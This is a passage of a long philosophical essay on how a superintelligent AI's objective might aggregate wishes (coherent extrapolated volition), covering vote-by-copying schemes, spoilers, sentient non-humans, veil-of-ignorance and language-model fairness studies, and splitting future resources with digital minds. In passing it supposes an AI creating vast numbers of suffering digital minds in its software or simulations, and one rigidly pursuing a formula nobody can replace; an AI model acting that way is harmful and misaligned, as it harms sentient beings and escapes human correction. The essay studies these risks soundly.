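Arbital keeps the idea that the strength of a wish matters and refers to Nick Bostrom's "parliamentary model", in which each delegate has limited influence but can use much of it on a single decision. Suppose 100 people each have 100 votes to spread over many questions. If 99 of them cast one vote each to keep a practice that hurts animals, and the other casts all 100 to end it, the practice ends by 100 votes to 99. Animal advocates would therefore have less reason to try to seize control of the AI.

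But weighting wishes by strength could also allow a super-beneficiary of preference, a being whose wishes are strong enough to outweigh everyone else's. If the AI simply adds up strengths, one being that cares ten billion times as much as a typical person can overrule all eight billion of us. That being would have to be in the base, but a living human who uploaded himself to a computer and strengthened his own wishes might already be in it. Measuring strength by emotion also favours ordinary fanatics, unless extrapolation would calm them down.

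Giving each agent a fixed number of votes prevents most of this. A fanatic can't cast more than 100 votes however much he cares, so two people who cast all of theirs against him can outvote him. The drawback, shared by every method that gives agents an equal say, is that someone who faces torture gets no more votes than someone with only minor worries.

### Rival ways of counting people

A commenter on the Arbital article imagines five people who each propose a different rule. Alice would give every living person equal weight, and Bob would include every creature whose wishes an AI could plausibly extrapolate. Carol, who is rich, would weight people by their present influence. Dennis would count all humans who have ever lived, and Evelyn, who has many children, would count the people who would have existed in future generations. The commenter doubts that any of these rules is so natural that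 people would stop arguing for the others.

The commenter gives a reason to take something like Carol's rule seriously, though it may sound the least fair. If the aim is to stop people from fighting over AI, each person needs enough influence to have no reason to break away, and equal weights would greatly reduce the influence of almost every researcher, investor and regulator. More resources for everybody would ease the conflict among people who only want happy, normal lives, but would do less for people who care about what happens elsewhere, because those people's aims compete. Views about distribution are often about what happens elsewhere. Someone who thinks the whole future should maximise total welfare won't be satisfied with more resources for themselves.

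Arbital defends counting the wishes of living people as a Schelling point, an option that people can settle on because each expects the others to settle on it too. This group includes everyone in the current political process, and the dead can't withdraw their support. If most idealised people thought it fair to consult someone who had died, such as the physicist Leo Szilard, they could still choose to. Arbital would also include young children, members of uncontacted tribes, and any frozen patients whom doctors could revive. These people can't take part in politics, but they will be present in the future, and ignoring powerless living people seems worse than ignoring dead ones.

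This is a reasonable argument for starting with living humans, but a weaker reason to think they will treat outsiders fairly. A human who expects a super-beneficiary to vote for maximising total welfare has a selfish reason to keep it out of the base, and extrapolation might or might not remove that reason. The boundary is also simple only as long as everyone can tell who counts as a living person.

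### A trillion copies

Wei Dai, a computer engineer, invented a story in which that is no longer clear. In 2045, a project is a week away from running CEV. A rival called Dr Evil can't build his own AI in time, but he can scan his brain and store it as software. CEV gives every human equal weight, and a scanned human presumably counts as one, so he decides to make a trillion copies of himself. He has room for only a few hundred uncompressed copies, but near-identical files compress very well. He gives each copy a small unique experience, in case exact duplicates count only once, and packs them all into one archive.

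If there are eight billion other people, the copies have 99.2% of the weight. Extrapolation might make Dr Evil kinder, but the rule for distributing welfare would still be whatever one man would want after reflection.

The same thing could happen unintentionally. A scientist might split into trillions of copies, have each test a different hypothesis, and merge them when one finds the answer. If the AI ran the extrapolation while the copies existed, the scientist would dominate it. Groups with high birth rates also gain weight this way, though much more slowly.

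Whose welfare the AI should promote is a separate question from who should choose its objective. The AI could count the welfare of Dr Evil's copies in full, if they have any, without giving them nearly every vote on how to treat everyone else. One could accept this result on the grounds that, if nearly all conscious beings are copies of Dr Evil, perhaps it is important to give them what they want, but this confuses the two questions. In the story, the copies decide the vote even though they are stored in an archive that nobody ever runs, and so presumably have no welfare.

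### Preventing votes by copying

The simplest remedy is a cut-off date. If the AI consults only people who were alive in 2000, copies made in 2045 get no vote. Dr Evil couldn't gain influence by killing his opponents either, provided the AI could still extrapolate the wishes of people who had died since 2000. However, any date favours groups that grew quickly before it. If growth after 2000 gives a group no extra weight, it is hard to explain why growth between 1900 and 2000 should. A cut-off also excludes everyone born later, including digital minds created for reasons other than winning votes. The date would be easier to defend if people agreed on it before anyone could copy minds, because nobody would yet know how to exploit it.

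The AI could instead count very similar minds as one, but this would also reduce the influence of ordinary majorities. Suppose 90 out of 100 people think much alike, while the other ten differ both from them and from one another. The 90 would share one vote, while the other ten would have one each. The AI would also need to know how similar two minds must be to count as one. If they had to be nearly identical, Dr Evil could vary his copies until they passed as different people, but a looser test would merge people who merely had similar upbringings.

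A third possibility is that copies share the vote of the person they came from. Dr Evil's trillion copies would have one vote between them, so he would gain nothing by making them. The scientist's copies wouldn't distort the result either. The AI would need a record of who was copied from whom, but it wouldn't have to measure similarity or pick a date.

Sharing a vote seems the best of these remedies if the extrapolation happens soon after copying becomes possible, but it becomes less fair with time. A copy that had led its own life for 500 years would still have a trillionth of a vote, while a newborn human would have a whole one. The rule also doesn't cover minds that designers build from scratch, so a company that could make a trillion new minds with its own opinions could gain a trillion votes without copying anyone.

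Other proposals avoid this problem but create new ways to influence the outcome. Weighting minds by how much computing they do would give the archive no votes, but it would favour whoever could afford the most computers. The AI could ask what a panel of moral philosophers would want on reflection, but somebody would have to choose the panel. It could also consult all possible human minds, so that making more actual ones had no effect, but whoever defined "human mind" could use the definition to control the outcome.

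### Selfish majorities and spoilers

A fair count can still give a terrible result, as in Yudkowsky's case of a selfish majority that would let anyone create artificial people and torture them. He would not change the starting procedure to prevent this, but he would let the programmers, or a "Last Judge" who had seen the result, stop the AI before it acted. Arbital suggests a procedure with two checks:

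1. The AI extrapolates everyone's wishes as if there were going to be no check.
2. It extrapolates the wishes of the people who contributed to the project, weighted by their contribution, and asks only whether the first result is too horrible to allow.
3. If they reject it, the AI extrapolates everyone again but leaves out any part of a person that would ignore other people's welfare if it had unchecked power. The contributors vote on this result too, and the AI shuts down safely if they reject it.

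Anyone who complains about being left out at the third step is asking for consideration they would refuse to others. That is a fair answer to the selfish majority. But the procedure gives contributors a power nobody else has, even though they can only say yes or no, and it protects artificial people only if contributors care about them.

Thomas Cederborg identified a separate problem with bargaining in the parliamentary model. What delegates can demand depends on what will happen if they don't reach a deal. Bostrom's original proposal used a random dictator as this baseline, so each delegate had some chance of taking complete control. This gives great power to spoilers, who want other people's lives to go badly and aren't just making threats.

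Suppose that 1% of people are spoilers. A kind dictator would give an ordinary person a life worth +1, while a spoiler with the same resources would give that person a life worth −100. Having no share of the resources is worth 0. An ordinary person's expected welfare under a random dictator is

0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01.

This is slightly worse than nothing, so ordinary people would do better to let the spoilers have all the resources in exchange for being left alone.

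More generally, if a fraction p of people are spoilers, the expected value is 1 − 101p, and they can demand up to 101p of the resources. Spoilers who make up half a percent of the population could therefore claim about half the resources. Copying makes this easier, since a single spoiler in a world of eight billion people would need about 80 million copies to reach 1% of the population.

Yudkowsky accepted Cederborg's point in a note added to Arbital in 2023. He called it more than enough reason not to start from a random dictator. He also said that anyone who can't reliably notice such a problem, potentially including himself, isn't reliable enough to implement CEV.

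Adding up the strengths of people's wishes would usually defeat the spoilers, because their victims' wish not to suffer would be much stronger in total. The method that allows a super-beneficiary therefore also protects people from cruelty. But it protects only those whose wishes the AI consults, which excludes the artificial people whom the selfish majority wants to hurt.

### Whether every sentient being should have a say

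The obvious solution is to include the possible victims among those whose wishes are extrapolated. In *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning*, Moret proposes "Sentientist CEV", which would extrapolate the wishes of all sentient beings, including animals and any digital minds that can feel. He thinks a being should be included if there is a non-negligible chance that it is sentient.

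Moret compares ordinary CEV with a version that extrapolates only men's wishes. We wouldn't accept that version if we could include everyone, because the risk would be too great that men, even on reflection, might not care about women's interests as much as their own. Moret thinks that relying on humans to care about other sentient beings is even riskier. People tend to care more about those who are close or similar to them, and they already inflict enormous suffering on farmed animals for the sake of taste.

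The harm could also be much greater than anything men could do to women. A suffering digital mind may be easy to copy and need little attention to keep running, and people may not recognise that it is suffering. An AI might create vast numbers of such minds as parts of its own software or in simulations of history. It might also help humans spread wild animals to other planets. If the victims had a say, their wish to stop suffering would count directly, even if humans cared little about it.

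Arbital gives three reasons against including other mammals:

- Including them could make a mistake permanent. If humans would decide on reflection that animals matter, CEV will act on that anyway.
- Extrapolated animals might want terrible things, such as a world in which they rule over other suffering animals.
- People disagree about animals, and programmers have no special reason to side with those who care about them. It seems fair for animal advocates to use some of their own influence to protect animals.

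According to Arbital, the first two reasons would also justify consulting only the people who built the AI, since they too could decide on reflection to include everyone else. The argument therefore depends mostly on the third reason and on the fact that animals can't support or oppose the project. Moret replies that infants and people with severe disabilities can't oppose it either, but Yudkowsky would include them. Moret also appeals to the democratic principle that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it. He expects predators' wishes to count for much less than their victims' wish not to suffer.

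Moret seems right that a being's inability to object is a poor reason to ignore it. But votes may not be the best way to protect it. If the Earth's quintillions of insects and other animals were all sentient and had equal votes, humans would have less than a hundred-millionth of the total. Weighting votes by the strength of each wish might help, but would require comparing an ant's wishes with a person's. A designer could instead make the AI count animals' welfare regardless of what humans wanted. Yudkowsky refuses to build in that kind of moral principle, though deciding who gets a vote is also a moral choice.

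Moret does address one way an AI could manipulate the base. If it tried to satisfy everyone who would exist after its actions, it could create huge numbers of digital minds with very simple, easily satisfied wishes. He therefore proposes that it consult only the beings that exist when it acts. New beings would join the base once they existed, and the beings already in it would take this into account when deciding whom to create. This stops the AI from choosing whose wishes it has to satisfy, but it doesn't stop Dr Evil, whose copies would join as soon as he made them, unless they had to share his vote.

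Moret is unsure whether anyone should try to implement his proposal. An AI that valued digital minds would have more reason to create them than one that didn't, and it might create large numbers of them and then fail to detect their suffering. People who prefer ordinary CEV might also react so strongly against the proposal that animals and digital minds ended up worse off.

### What people choose behind a veil of ignorance

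Nobody can run an extrapolation, but researchers can ask people to choose a rule under conditions that make it harder to favour themselves. John Rawls imagined people choosing principles for a society from behind a veil of ignorance, without knowing their own place in it. He predicted that they would protect the worst off, while Harsanyi predicted that they would maximise total welfare.

Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023), in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, tested this in five online studies with 2,508 participants. Each participant joined a group of four that harvested trees for a cash bonus with help from an AI assistant. The other three members were computer bots, but only participants in the fourth study knew this beforehand. Some fields had many more trees than others. Participants could tell the assistant to collect as many trees as possible, which meant helping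 in the richest fields, or to help whoever was most disadvantaged. Some participants chose before learning which field they had, and a control group chose afterwards.

People behind the veil chose to help the worst off more often than the control group did in four of the five studies. Their odds of doing so were 9.3 times as high in the first study, 2.6 times in the second, 2.2 times in the third and 4.5 times in the fourth. If half the control group made this choice, odds 2.6 times as high would mean that about 72% of the veil group did. The first estimate is very imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.7 to 37.6. The second and third studies were much larger, so their lower figures are probably a better guide.

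The researchers then gave people a new field, where some stood to gain by switching principles, and asked whether they would choose the same one again. In the second study, 66% of those who had chosen behind the veil to help the worst off kept that choice when it would cost them money, against 30% in the control group. Among those who had chosen to maximise the harvest, the corresponding figures were only 29% and 33%. This may be the most relevant finding for a designer who wants an objective that people will still endorse later.

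Participants also explained their choices. In the first study, whether they mentioned fairness accounted for about 51% of the variation in choices behind the veil, while attitudes to risk accounted for 6.5% and political views for 2.5% or less. This suggests that people weren't only trying to protect themselves against getting a bad field. But they gave their explanations after choosing, so some may have mentioned fairness because it sounded respectable.

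Two of the variations make the results harder to interpret. In the fourth study, people behind the veil still favoured the worst-off position even though they knew the other players were bots. Concern for the other players' welfare can't explain that, since bots don't benefit from trees. In the fifth study, the researchers replaced the descriptions of the principles with the labels "Principle A" and "Principle B", and the veil no longer had a clear effect on the choice. Participants could still see charts of who would get what, so the wording of the descriptions seems to have mattered.

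Because the experiment offered only two options, it couldn't show how much priority people wanted to give the worst off. Weidinger and colleagues call helping the worst off a "prioritarian" principle, but it could follow from leximin, a high γ or many egalitarian rules. They note that in earlier experiments by Frohlich and colleagues, which offered other options, people supported a hybrid that guaranteed everyone a minimum and then, to some extent, maximised.

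Such a floor would treat super-beneficiaries differently than any of the three rules would. Suppose that the human and the super-beneficiary must each have a welfare of at least 10, and that the AI maximises total welfare after that. The human gets 10 of the 100 units and the super-beneficiary gets the other 90. If there are many copies of the super-beneficiary, each needs only a hundredth of a unit to reach the floor, so the human keeps 10 units as long as there are no more than 9,000 copies. Beyond that number, 100 units aren't enough to bring everyone to the floor, and the rule needs a further principle to determine who falls below it.

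### What language models choose

Language models learn from much human writing about fairness, so their choices might seem a convenient substitute for ours. *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models* (Hosseini and Khanna, 2025) compared four models from 2024 with people who had answered the same problems in an earlier study. The task in each problem was to find the fairest way to divide a few indivisible goods among people who valued them differently.

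An example from the paper shows how the rules can favour different divisions. Two people are to share three goods, worth 45, 20 and 35 to the first person and 35, 40 and 25 to the second. If we treat these values as welfare, three of the possible divisions compare as follows.

| Welfare of the two people | Total | Sum of square roots | Gini score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 and 35, with one good unused | 70 | 11.8 | 140 |
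| 45 and 65 | 110 | 14.8 | 200 |
| 80 and 40 | 120 | 15.3 | 200 |

The total sum and the square-root rule rank 80 and 40 above 45 and 65, leximin ranks 45 and 65 higher, and the Gini rule ranks the two distributions equally. Only someone who cared about nothing except equality would choose 35 and 35, which leaves both people worse off than 45 and 65 would.

In the earlier study, people often chose the division with the smallest gap, but the models rarely did so unless that division had some other attraction. They more often looked for envy-free divisions, where nobody would prefer someone else's share to their own. Claude 3.5 Sonnet proposed envy-free divisions in 51.1% of its answers, compared with 43.8% for people. People also used money to even things out, but among the models only GPT-4o did so.

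The results changed when the models chose from a menu instead of working out a division themselves. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet then consistently preferred equality. Finding an equal division takes more calculation than recognising one, so their earlier answers may partly reflect weak reasoning. When the prompt didn't mention fairness, the models tended to maximise total welfare. Inferring a model's view of distribution from any one of these formats would be risky, and newer models may behave differently in all of them.

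A draft by Neuman (2026), in *Justice After Identity*, compares humans, base models and fine-tuned models on classic moral dilemmas, including versions with Rawlsian limits on what the chooser knows about identity. Its premise is that a model might approach impartiality by combining many human points of view, whereas Rawls tried to exclude them. Combining them would still leave open how much each should count, just as CEV leaves open how much each person's wishes should count.

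### From present choices to idealised ones

These experiments are weak evidence about what idealised people would choose. They mostly concern trees, goods or money, and choices about resources can't by themselves show whether people favour priority or the total sum. An experiment that could show this would have to tell people how much welfare each option produces and persuade them to take the figures literally. People who are used to thinking about money might still discount gains to the better-off, even though the welfare figures already include that discount.

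The populations were also small and fixed. Nobody in the tree-harvesting game had to decide whether to create more players, or whether to give every tree to a player who could get a thousand times as much from each one. Someone who would gladly help the worst-off of four people might reject the principle of helping the worst-off on learning that it also gives almost everything to a being that is nearly impossible to help, or they might keep the principle and accept that result.

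Extrapolation is meant to include this kind of learning. The closest Weidinger and colleagues came was asking people to choose again from a new position, in sessions that averaged about 11 minutes in the first two studies and 21 in the third. All the participants were adults living in the United Kingdom who had signed up for online studies. Weidinger and colleagues recommend testing more principles and more cultures, which would give a better picture of what people think now but wouldn't show whether further reflection would bring people's views closer together.

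Using a veil of ignorance also requires deciding who is behind it. In the experiments, each participant could occupy one of four positions. If the positions include one human and a thousand copies of a super-beneficiary, a chooser who is equally likely to be anyone has a 1 in 1,001 chance of being the human. If the chooser maximises expected welfare, the copies get everything. If the chooser protects the worst off, the human gets half the resources. If only humans are behind the veil, the chooser is certain to be human and has no selfish reason to give the copies anything.

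## Dividing the future between competing rules

The choice of rule would matter less if the AI could nearly satisfy several of them at once. Shulman and Bostrom compare three policies for dividing the future's resources:

- Humans get 100%.
- Super-beneficiaries get 100%.
- Super-beneficiaries get 99.99% and humans get 0.01%.

Someone who adds up welfare prefers the second policy, but loses only about one part in ten thousand under the third. Shulman and Bostrom think the third might also be at least 90% as good as the first from an ordinary human point of view, because humanity's 0.01% share would be far more than it has now. *No Easy Eutopia*, one of the "Better Futures" essays that the research organisation Forethought published in 2025, puts the number of galaxies our descendants could affect at 20 billion, so a 0.01% share would be two million galaxies.

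### Why both sides can do well

The split works because the two sides benefit differently from extra resources. On the total view, achievable welfare is proportional to resources, so giving up 1% of them reduces it by 1%. The benefit to ordinary human interests levels off, since a person who already has perfect health, a very long life and great wealth gains little from another galaxy.

In the table below, x is the human share, and human interests follow the curve x/(x + 0.00001). The curve is invented, with a constant that roughly reproduces Shulman and Bostrom's estimate. The last column is for people whose view is linear, perhaps because they want as many flourishing humans as possible. The total view's column ignores the small amount that humans contribute to the total.

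| Human share | Total view | Human interests that level off | Linear human view |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.001% | 99.999% | 50% | 0.001% |
| 0.01% | 99.99% | 91% | 0.01% |
| 1% | 99% | 99.9% | 1% |
| 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% |

Suppose that without a split, one side will win everything, and the probability that humans win is p. If human interests level off, humans should prefer the split that gives them 0.01% unless p is above 91%. Supporters of the total view should prefer the same split unless p is below 0.01%. Both sides therefore gain from the split when p is between 0.01% and 91%.

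If the human view is linear, humans should accept the 0.01% share only if p is below 0.01%, and the other side should accept it only if p is above 0.01%. The same conflict arises with any other share. A split would guarantee each side something, but a linear view attaches no extra value to certainty.

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, another essay in the series, also concludes that two linear views are unlikely to gain much from trade. The exception is a "hybrid good", a single way of using resources that both views rate highly. For example, people who care only about bliss and people who care mainly about wisdom might agree to create beings with plenty of both.

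The total sum and the square-root rule are an example of this. When the AI had enough resources for 1,000 neutral lives, the sum favoured creating 368 minds and the square-root rule favoured 607. With twice the resources, both numbers would double, as would the maximum score under each rule, so both rules are linear in resources. Splitting the resources equally between the rules would achieve 91% of the maximum score under the sum and 93% under the square-root rule. But using all the resources to create 490 minds would achieve 95% and 96%, respectively.

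Leximin is harder to include because it doesn't score outcomes, so it can't be 90% satisfied. If humans were worse off than super-beneficiaries under the 99.99% split, leximin would still require giving humans more, however little they had left to gain. So a split can satisfy most human interests without satisfying every rule that protects humans.

### Would human interests still level off after reflection?

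Forethought suggests that reflecting with the help of superintelligent AI could lead many more people to linear views, so that their wishes would no longer level off. Wealth could have a similar effect, because people who have satisfied the wishes that level off may turn to those that don't. The timing of a bargain therefore matters, since people who might settle for a small share before they are rich might be much harder to satisfy later.

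Billionaires' giving today is weak evidence about whether extra wealth still serves their own interests. Forethought estimates that they could draw about $800 billion a year without reducing their fortunes, and that they give away about $50 billion, or 6% of that. They might be expected to give more if extra wealth added little to their own lives. But people also keep wealth for their heirs or to control companies, so low giving doesn't show that they still have a use for the money themselves.

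A view that puts an upper limit on value can still be almost linear in practice. *No Easy Eutopia* considers a limit on the value of the whole universe. If distant aliens already account for most of that value, our descendants can change the total only slightly, and over so small a range each addition is worth almost as much as the one before. A small share of the future is enough for such a view only if the limit applies to the value humanity adds and is fairly low.

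Some views with such a limit are also very sensitive to suffering. Suppose a view counts good and bad things separately, with the same limit for each, and a utopia around one star gets halfway to the limit on good things. If a civilisation fills 10²² stars with good things, except for one star's worth of things as bad as the utopia is good, the bad things cancel half of the achievable value, however good the rest is. People with this view would care more about what happened in the other 99.99% than about their own share. Shulman and Bostrom would include measures against the efficient production of misery in any compromise, even if these left humans somewhat worse off.

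### Floors, mixtures and parliaments

The simplest way to put a split into an objective is to guarantee humans a minimum and let the AI maximise total welfare with the rest. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, suggest three possible minimums, and consider the case for each weaker than for the one before:

- Everybody gets at least a fantastically good life.
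- Everybody gets at least one quadrillionth of the accessible universe's resources.
- Existing humanity controls a significant share, such as 10%.

Giving each of eight billion people a quadrillionth of the total would use only 0.0008% of it, but if there are 10²² stars, each person would get ten million. A 10% share would take about 12,500 times as much away from the total view. Bostrom and Shulman would also give past generations some consideration, perhaps more than 1% of humanity's allocation, since carrying out the wishes of the dead may benefit them.

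A floor does not depend on how much others stand to gain. If super-beneficiaries became a million times more efficient, humans would keep the same share. The drawback is that humans would also keep it if the super-beneficiaries were in agony and needed that share for relief.

A second design multiplies each rule's score by a weight, such as the designer's confidence in that rule, and adds the results. The outcome depends heavily on the units. Suppose the designer is 99% confident in human interests and 1% confident in the total view, and uses those figures as weights. Everything humans could want counts as 1 unit, and everything super-beneficiaries could enjoy counts as 10 billion. On the curve above, human interests gain most from the first resources they receive, at a rate of 100,000 units per whole stock of resources. After weighting, that rate is 99,000 for humans, against 100 million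 for super-beneficiaries, so the AI gives humans nothing despite the designer's 99% confidence in human interests.

The designer could instead score outcomes under each view as a fraction of that view's maximum. Humans then get about 3% of the resources with the same weights, about 0.3% with equal weights, and 0.03% if human interests have only 1% of the weight. In each case, both sides get more than 96% of what they could have had. Shulman and Bostrom recognise that some ways of handling moral uncertainty would give everything to super-beneficiaries even if that were probably a mistake. They find it more plausible to set aside at least some resources for existing humans.

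Even when each view's scores are fractions, maximising their weighted sum gives everything to a linear view with 51% of the weight and nothing to another with 49%. Multiplying the scores avoids this. *Intuitions of Compromise* (2024) contrasts the sum, which it says most attempts to combine values in AI use in some form, with the Nash product, which multiplies each party's gain. With equal weights, the product gives two linear views half the resources each. The units don't matter, because measuring one side's gains in units a million times smaller multiplies every product by a million and leaves the ranking unchanged. However, the designer must decide what counts as no gain, and a side that would do well without an agreement can use that advantage to demand more.

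The third design is a parliament, in which each moral theory gets delegates in proportion to its probability and the delegates bargain, as Bostrom (2009) suggested. Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, develop the idea and favour a version based on proportional chances voting, in which an option with 40% of the votes has a 40% chance of winning. This gives minority theories something to bargain with, whereas under majority rule a theory with 51% of the delegates could decide every vote.

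Suppose the total view has 60% of the delegates and human interests have 40%. Without a deal, the expected outcome is 60% of the maximum for the total view and 40% of the maximum for humans. Both sides gain from any deal that gives humans between about 0.0007% and 40% of everything, so the result depends on which side bargains better. A theory doesn't get more delegates for having much more at stake. Its delegates could still give up votes on minor questions to win the one that matters most to the theory, but if the only decision were how to divide everything, they would have nothing else to trade.

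The table shows what humans would get if human interests and the total view had equal weight.

| Design | Human interests level off | Human view is linear |
|---|---|---|
| Floor of 0.01%, then the total sum | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| Sum of scores, with total view's stakes 10 billion times larger | 0% | 0% |
| Sum of scores, each as a fraction of its maximum | 0.3% | Anything from 0% to 100% |
| Product of gains | 0.3% | 50% |
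| Parliament with proportional chances | 0.001% to 50% | 50%, or an even chance of everything |

A designer could adopt any of these without believing that it describes what is valuable. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) distinguishes the rule an AI uses to combine preferences from the standard by which we judge the result. For instance, if people disagree about whether a chatbot's answer is harmful, its developers might give most weight to the people it could harm. They could do so because they give priority to the worse off, or because the people affected know more about the harm. A total utilitarian could likewise support a floor for humans because it prevents a war.

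This makes compromise easier, but it helps less if a very powerful AI treats the formula as its final goal. A workable rule can be a poor guide in new circumstances, and the AI will keep following it if nobody can replace it. The paper favours having many AI systems follow norms that people have negotiated, rather than having one system maximise humanity's combined preferences. Where a system has little effect on outsiders, its users could pursue their own goals without agreeing with anyone else. This also divides the future, but super-beneficiaries and humans would still have to negotiate over resources they both wanted.

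### Conflicts that a split can't settle

Forethought describes a division in which people with common-sense values turn the Milky Way into their utopia and total utilitarians take the other galaxies. This looks promising because, as Bostrom and Shulman point out, on total views welfare counts equally wherever and whenever it exists. The total utilitarians' share could mostly be in distant galaxies and the far future.

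At first, though, everyone needs the same resources, because any journey to another galaxy must start from here. Bostrom and Shulman warn that a society with access to space could quickly outgrow those without it and leave them powerless. A promise of two million galaxies is worth little to humans if the other side will be able to break it by the time anyone arrives.

Some people may also want the same place for incompatible purposes. Forethought imagines Annie and Bob, who both value worship but worship different deities, and Claudia, who cares mostly about the environment. Annie may gain more from trading with Claudia than with Bob, although she and Bob seem to have more in common. Similarly, two groups might find it harder to agree if both treasured the Earth than if one of them wanted only distant galaxies.

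The conflict is harder to resolve if one side thinks the beings the other side favours shouldn't exist. The *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* contrasts a "humanity forever" view, on which a great future must have recognisably human values, with a "worthy successor" view, on which it must be radically different. The thread raises the possibility of trade between them. This could work if supporters of the first view mainly wanted a large human civilisation somewhere. If they thought a future with powerful AI successors was a failure wherever those successors lived, no share of the resources would compensate them.

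Person-affecting views need not cause this problem. Someone who thinks we have no reason to create happy beings has no use for most distant galaxies, and may be content to let others fill them as long as existing people do well. People who think creating those beings would be wrong are the ones who object.

Bargaining also invites threats. In Forethought's example, Alice doesn't care about animals but threatens to mistreat them unless Bob, who does, gives her resources. Bob must either give up resources or risk the animals suffering. The spoilers who could exploit a random dictator would have the same kind of power in bargaining. Forethought therefore thinks preventing such threats could be worthwhile even if it requires large sacrifices.

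### The basic-income problem

A division can also fail because one side grows in number. An equal basic income, which people often propose in case AI puts humans out of work, could quickly run into this problem if digital minds received it too.

Suppose a state has a million humans and distributes 10 million units a year, and a human needs one unit a year to survive. At the rate of exchange from the start, a digital mind needs only 1/120 of a unit. If there are 1,000 digital minds and their number doubles every month, the annual payment starts at almost 10 units per head. After a little over 13 months, there are nine million digital minds and the payment has fallen to one unit. It takes another seven months to fall below what a digital mind needs. During those seven months, humans can't survive on the payment, although every digital mind receives more than it needs.

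The new minds might work and add to the budget by paying taxes, but Shulman and Bostrom expect that competition could push their wages down towards the cost of running them, leaving little to tax. Giving the money to whoever benefits most would be even worse for humans, since the amount that supports a human for three days would support a digital mind for about a year.

Setting aside a fixed share for humans would protect them from this growth, but each person's portion would still shrink as the human population grew. With 0.01% of 10²² stars, eight billion people would have about 125 million stars each. If the human population doubled every 50 years, each person's portion would fall to one star in about 1,350 years. Guaranteeing each person a minimum amount would therefore eventually require some limit on the number of people.

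One remedy is to require anyone who creates a mind to post a bond large enough to meet its needs. In the example, if the bond earned 2% a year, about 0.42 units would support a digital mind indefinitely. New minds would then bring their own income and wouldn't reduce anyone else's payment. Reproduction would slow down too, since 20 months of doubling would require over 400 million units in bonds. Another remedy is a quota of reproductive permits, which would limit numbers directly, but someone would have to decide who gets them.

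A bond that covers only a mind's running costs doesn't guarantee it a good life. Bostrom and Shulman would prohibit creating minds that wouldn't have adequately good lives, pointing out that companies and states may create minds without a parent's concern for them. Enforcing this prohibition would require monitoring any computer that could run a mind, including privately owned ones. They suggest that a digital inspector could search a machine, report any crime and then erase its own memory of everything else.

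### Would we accept the same limits for humans?

Limits on digital reproduction may look like discrimination, since many people regard having children as a basic liberty. To guard against discrimination, Shulman and Bostrom rely on their principle of Substrate Non-Discrimination, under which a being's moral status doesn't depend on what it is made of. Under a second principle, Ontogeny Non-Discrimination, moral status doesn't depend on how a being came into existence. Both principles apply only to beings with the same functions and conscious experience, so neither settles how to treat a digital mind that is very different from us.

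Equal moral status doesn't always require equal treatment. For example, a doctor may give a life-saving treatment to a younger patient who will benefit more from it. Bostrom and Shulman also think a state could limit the political power of copies that someone made illegally, to remove the incentive to make them.

They would test such a measure by asking whether we would accept it for non-digital minds in similar circumstances. Bonds and quotas seem to pass, as the example of the garden-waste reactor suggests. The same reasoning supports making copies share a vote. To be fair, such a law would have to apply to anyone who could copy themselves, including a human who had uploaded himself.

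It is less clear that a permanent share for humans passes the test. Shulman and Bostrom compare it to protecting minorities that are expensive to support, such as elderly people, disabled people, white rhinos and the British Royal Family. The comparison with elderly and disabled people supports giving humans what they need, which might be far less than two million galaxies. The Royal Family is a closer parallel because the human share would also be a privilege based on descent, but this comparison won't persuade people who would abolish the monarchy. The stronger argument for the share is that it takes very little from the other side and may prevent a conflict.

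Humans would also need a way to keep their share after digital minds had become more numerous and more capable. To minds that think a thousand times faster than we do, an 80-year human life would last 80,000 years. Bostrom and Shulman observe that if wars and revolutions were as frequent in digital minds' subjective time as they are now in ours, a human would have to survive an implausible number of them. They suggest "treaty bots", AIs that two distrustful parties design or inspect together to enforce an agreement. The arrangement fails if one party can hide a flaw from the other.

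Shulman and Bostrom also consider creating a large majority of happy digital minds that want to uphold the arrangement. Applying their own test, they acknowledge that many people would object to engineering human children to respect their elders' property. They reply that a child has a natural starting point that parents could leave alone, whereas a programmer has to give a digital mind some preferences. They add that an engineered wish might conflict with a child's deeper inclinations, but a designer might be able to avoid such conflicts in a digital mind.

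The first reply shows that designers can't avoid choosing, but not that they may choose whatever suits humans. Bostrom and Shulman themselves say that engineered consent isn't a reliable safeguard, and that we should avoid creating a mind likely to be miserable even if it would approve of its own creation. So the digital minds' support for the arrangement could help keep it stable, but would be weak evidence that it was fair to them.
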